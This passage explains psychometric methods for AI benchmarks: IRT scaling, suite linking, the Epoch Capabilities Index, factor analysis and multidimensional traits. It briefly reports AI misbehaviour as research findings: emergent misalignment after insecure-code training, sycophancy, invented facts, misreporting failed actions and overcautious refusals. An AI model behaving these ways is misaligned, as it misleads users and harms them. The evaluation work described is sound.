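The difference in difficulty is less certain than it looks because each of the three fits has its own zero point. If the 46 models tested on Wordle were weaker than the 69 tested on GPQA, Wordle items would look harder than GPQA items of equal difficulty.

The one-parameter version also can't change a ranking if every model takes the same items, since θ then depends only on how many items a model passed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists this property, the sufficiency of sum scores, as one reason the one-parameter Rasch model has special status. With two parameters, each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so the weights come from the data. They reflect how well an item separates models, which may be unrelated to how much a failure would matter to a traveller.

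### Linking suites that share models or items

Suppose the railway's consultant has a separate suite with its own scale, and two models have taken both suites. They score 0.0 and 1.0 on the railway's scale and 0.8 and 2.8 on the consultant's. One railway unit therefore equals two of the consultant's, and the railway's zero lies at 0.8:

railway θ = (consultant θ − 0.8) ÷ 2

A third model that took only the consultant's suite and scored 1.8 would score 0.5 on the railway's scale. Shared items can link the suites in the same way, using their difficulties in place of θ. Analysts normally use many links and fit everything at once, because with only two links they wouldn't notice if one was faulty.

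Links between suites are often faulty because benchmarks with the same name may not be the same test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. If two suites share a benchmark but run it with different prompts or agent software, linking them will make a difference in setup look like a difference in ability.

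A growing suite needs a way to add items without changing models' existing scores. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applies *fixed parameter calibration*, an established technique in educational testing, to language-model benchmarks. The evaluator gives the new items to models already placed on the scale, holds the existing values fixed, and estimates only the new items' discrimination (a) and difficulty (b). If models with a θ of 0 pass a new item 27% of the time and models with a θ of 2 pass it 73% of the time, its difficulty and discrimination are both 1.

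Fixing the difficulty values preserves old scores, but also any errors in the original difficulty estimates. If an item leaks into training data, it becomes easier for newer models while its fixed difficulty stays the same, so all of them get too high a θ. An evaluator can check for this by occasionally re-estimating the old difficulties on new models and by keeping some of the linking items private.

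### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind for AI models treats each whole benchmark as a single item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models across years, which no single benchmark allows. Weak models all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and strong models all do almost perfectly on the older WinoGrande. Their formula has the same shape as the one for items:

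expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimised the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values, and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They acknowledge that one number can't capture everything a model can do, but used one to see how well the simplest version would work.

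Epoch AI now publishes a version of this as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian fit instead of least squares, so each model gets a range of plausible values. In this fit, some benchmarks can be noisier than others, and scores are expected to vary most near 50%. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because Epoch AI fixes these two scores, only the other models have intervals, which show how far each might be from the two fixed points.

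Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0, and corrects for known faults in the benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.40 ÷ 0.57, or 0.70. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, only the best one counts. This suits an index of models' best performance, though it favours models tested in many settings.

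In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174. The formula can convert this into expected benchmark scores. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Claude Fable 5.2 should get about 91% on WeirdML, and a model five points lower on the index should get about 87%. Both should get more than 99% on ARC-AGI. Because of its steeper slope, ARC-AGI separated models near 145 very well, but it is almost useless for comparing these two.

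The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain for the opposite reason. Most models still score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard such benchmarks are.

An ECI score also changes over time. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data together, so new results can shift a model's score even if nobody has retested that model. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give its date.

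Some evidence suggests that the scale measures more than skill at benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But a high score doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

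### Factor analysis and the general factor

*Factor analysis* uses the correlations between tests to estimate how many traits are needed to explain the scores. The simplest version assumes that each score is the sum of one general factor, multiplied by that test's *loading*, and a part unique to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor's share of the variance is the average squared loading, which here is about 65%.

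*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 88 from GLUE, an older set of language tasks. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance. A later study of 591 models on 12 tests, by Ilić and Gignac, again found a general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. But *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) explained the results of 29 models on 27 tasks with three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

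Most newer studies find a large general factor, but their estimates of its size differ. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of agents, the factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation across benchmarks but only a third of the variation across individual tasks.

These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and each test adds variation of its own with a standard deviation of 5 points. The general factor then accounts for 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variance. If the analyst keeps only the leading models, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 3 points, the share drops to 3² ÷ (3² + 5²), or about 26%, although the tests are the same. Leaderboards that mix tiny models with large ones will therefore tend to show a strong general factor, but it would be much less useful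 to a company choosing between two leading models.

A general factor isn't proof of a single mechanism, either. Training a larger model on more data usually improves its arithmetic, knowledge and reading at the same time, so these skills would be correlated across models even if they relied on separate mechanisms.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If capability varies so much between models, a safety benchmark may measure it by accident. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They computed a capability score for dozens of models using principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, tracked capability closely. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers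 to. Ren and colleagues want safety research to focus on properties that can improve independently of general capability.

Later results from Desai and colleagues support the warning for the bias benchmark BBQ, but not for OR-Bench's test of needless refusals. The weak agreement between safety benchmarks with the same label also means that they can't all be measuring only capability.

If stronger models keep correct answers more often, travellers benefit whatever the reason. A high correlation with capability becomes a problem when someone credits the improvement to safety training. Suppose a provider's new model raises the hold rate from 0.82 to 0.90, and the provider credits better training against sycophancy. If other models of the same general capability average 0.88, only two of the eight points need an explanation beyond capability.

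### Where a single trait fails

When every item's discrimination is positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to pass each item, so one of the railway's two models would have to be better in all four families. But model A is better at holding to correct answers and handling harmless requests, while model B is better at avoiding invented facts and reporting truthfully.

Chance could easily explain the 2-point gap on inventing facts, but the 20-point gap on truthful reporting is harder to dismiss.

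If the company allowed negative discriminations, the formula would fit all eight pass rates perfectly. This fit would not be evidence for the formula, because it would have as many free parameters as scores. Two values of θ, four difficulties and four discriminations make ten parameters, and fixing the scale removes two. The agent family would get a negative discrimination, implying that models that are better at keeping their answers are worse at reporting their work, but the only evidence for this would come from two models.

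Leading commercial models show reversals too. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates such scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating capability using only the benchmarks in one field. Because Epoch AI scales every field to match the general index, the results can show that a model is unusually good at maths, but not whether models are improving faster at maths than at programming.

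Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in the errors of their own formula. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, and Gemini models did the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different skills.

### Models with several traits

A *multidimensional* model gives each AI model several traits and each item a loading on each trait. With two traits, the formula becomes:

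P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here d sets the item's difficulty. Model A can now be higher on one trait and model B on the other. This version is *compensatory*, meaning that a strength in one trait can make up for a weakness in the other. That may be wrong for the railway's agent items, where the assistant has to notice that the refund failed and also report it. A *non-compensatory* model multiplies the chances of the two steps. If the assistant notices 90% of failures and reports 70% of those it notices, it passes 63% of the items. Noticing every failure would raise that only to 70% if the reporting rate stayed the same.

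*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a study from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends Epoch AI's index to four traits and adds human test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can produce both rankings. The four traits are named after the benchmarks most closely tied to them: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The four-trait model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-trait version did. A non-compensatory version, in which strength in one trait cannot make up for weakness in another, did not converge.

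The four traits depend partly on the researchers' assumptions, because only 6% of the cells in their table contained a score. Repeated runs found different sets of traits, even when the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every trait. All the runs found the same four traits only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six. The leading models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence in six of the runs, but not in the other four.

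The legacy trait is the least reliable because nobody had run its main benchmarks on the newest models. People appear to outperform models on it because the comparison relies on older models' scores, and the study treats this lead as an artefact of the data. Shared benchmarks can link two groups of models only if someone keeps running old tests on new models.

The railway couldn't fit even two traits to the scores of models A and B. With 30 models and four probe families, fitting two traits takes 66 free parameters for 120 scores, compared with 36 for one trait. Many of the 30 models would also be related, because developers release several sizes of one model, fine-tune each other's open models, or train small models on the replies of large ones. Thirty models from five model families may therefore provide little more evidence about how traits correlate than five unrelated models would, just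 as four wordings of one dispute provide less evidence than four disputes.

The four-trait study took advantage of this relatedness by assuming that each release in a model family improves on the last. That is reasonable for capabilities, but there is much less reason to expect it for a tendency such as sycophancy. An evaluator who made the same assumption about sycophancy could find improvement only because the analysis assumed it.

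### Whether behavioural tendencies are traits

Capabilities at least have a common cause in model size and training quality. It is less clear why a model that sticks to its answers under pressure should also avoid inventing facts or report its own mistakes.

The best evidence for broad tendencies comes from training experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful advice and expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to code. Good behaviour can spread as well. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to advise users on ethical dilemmas made it behave better when it faced dilemmas of its own. Neither kind of training should have had such wide effects if every tendency were separate.

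The evidence against underlying traits comes mostly from comparing different models. Tests that share a label, such as those in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, can rank the same models very differently. Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed with both an item and its opposite, such as being introverted and extraverted. The models' answers also didn't separate into the five factors that psychologists find in people.

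Both sets of findings can be true. A training experiment shows that one training change can shift several behaviours together within one model. Models on the market have been through many different training changes. One developer may have trained hard against flattery and another against invented facts, so a single scale needn't capture how their models differ. The experiments are more useful to a developer who wants to know what a new training method might disturb, while the correlations are more useful to a buyer comparing finished models.

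Some tendencies also don't fit the formula, because a model can fail by having either too much or too little of them. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' choice between three gambles, reckless and overcautious models both fail, so the chance of passing rises and then falls as appetite for risk grows. An evaluator can score each direction separately, for instance by using some items that only a reckless model would fail and others that only an overcautious one would.

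The company can test a proposed trait by using it to predict scores on a new probe. It would use three probes with different methods to estimate how strongly each of 30 models tends to keep correct answers, then predict the models' scores on a fourth probe not used in the estimate. General capability alone might predict those scores fairly well, so the trait has to predict them better than capability does. If it doesn't, the company should report the four probes separately.
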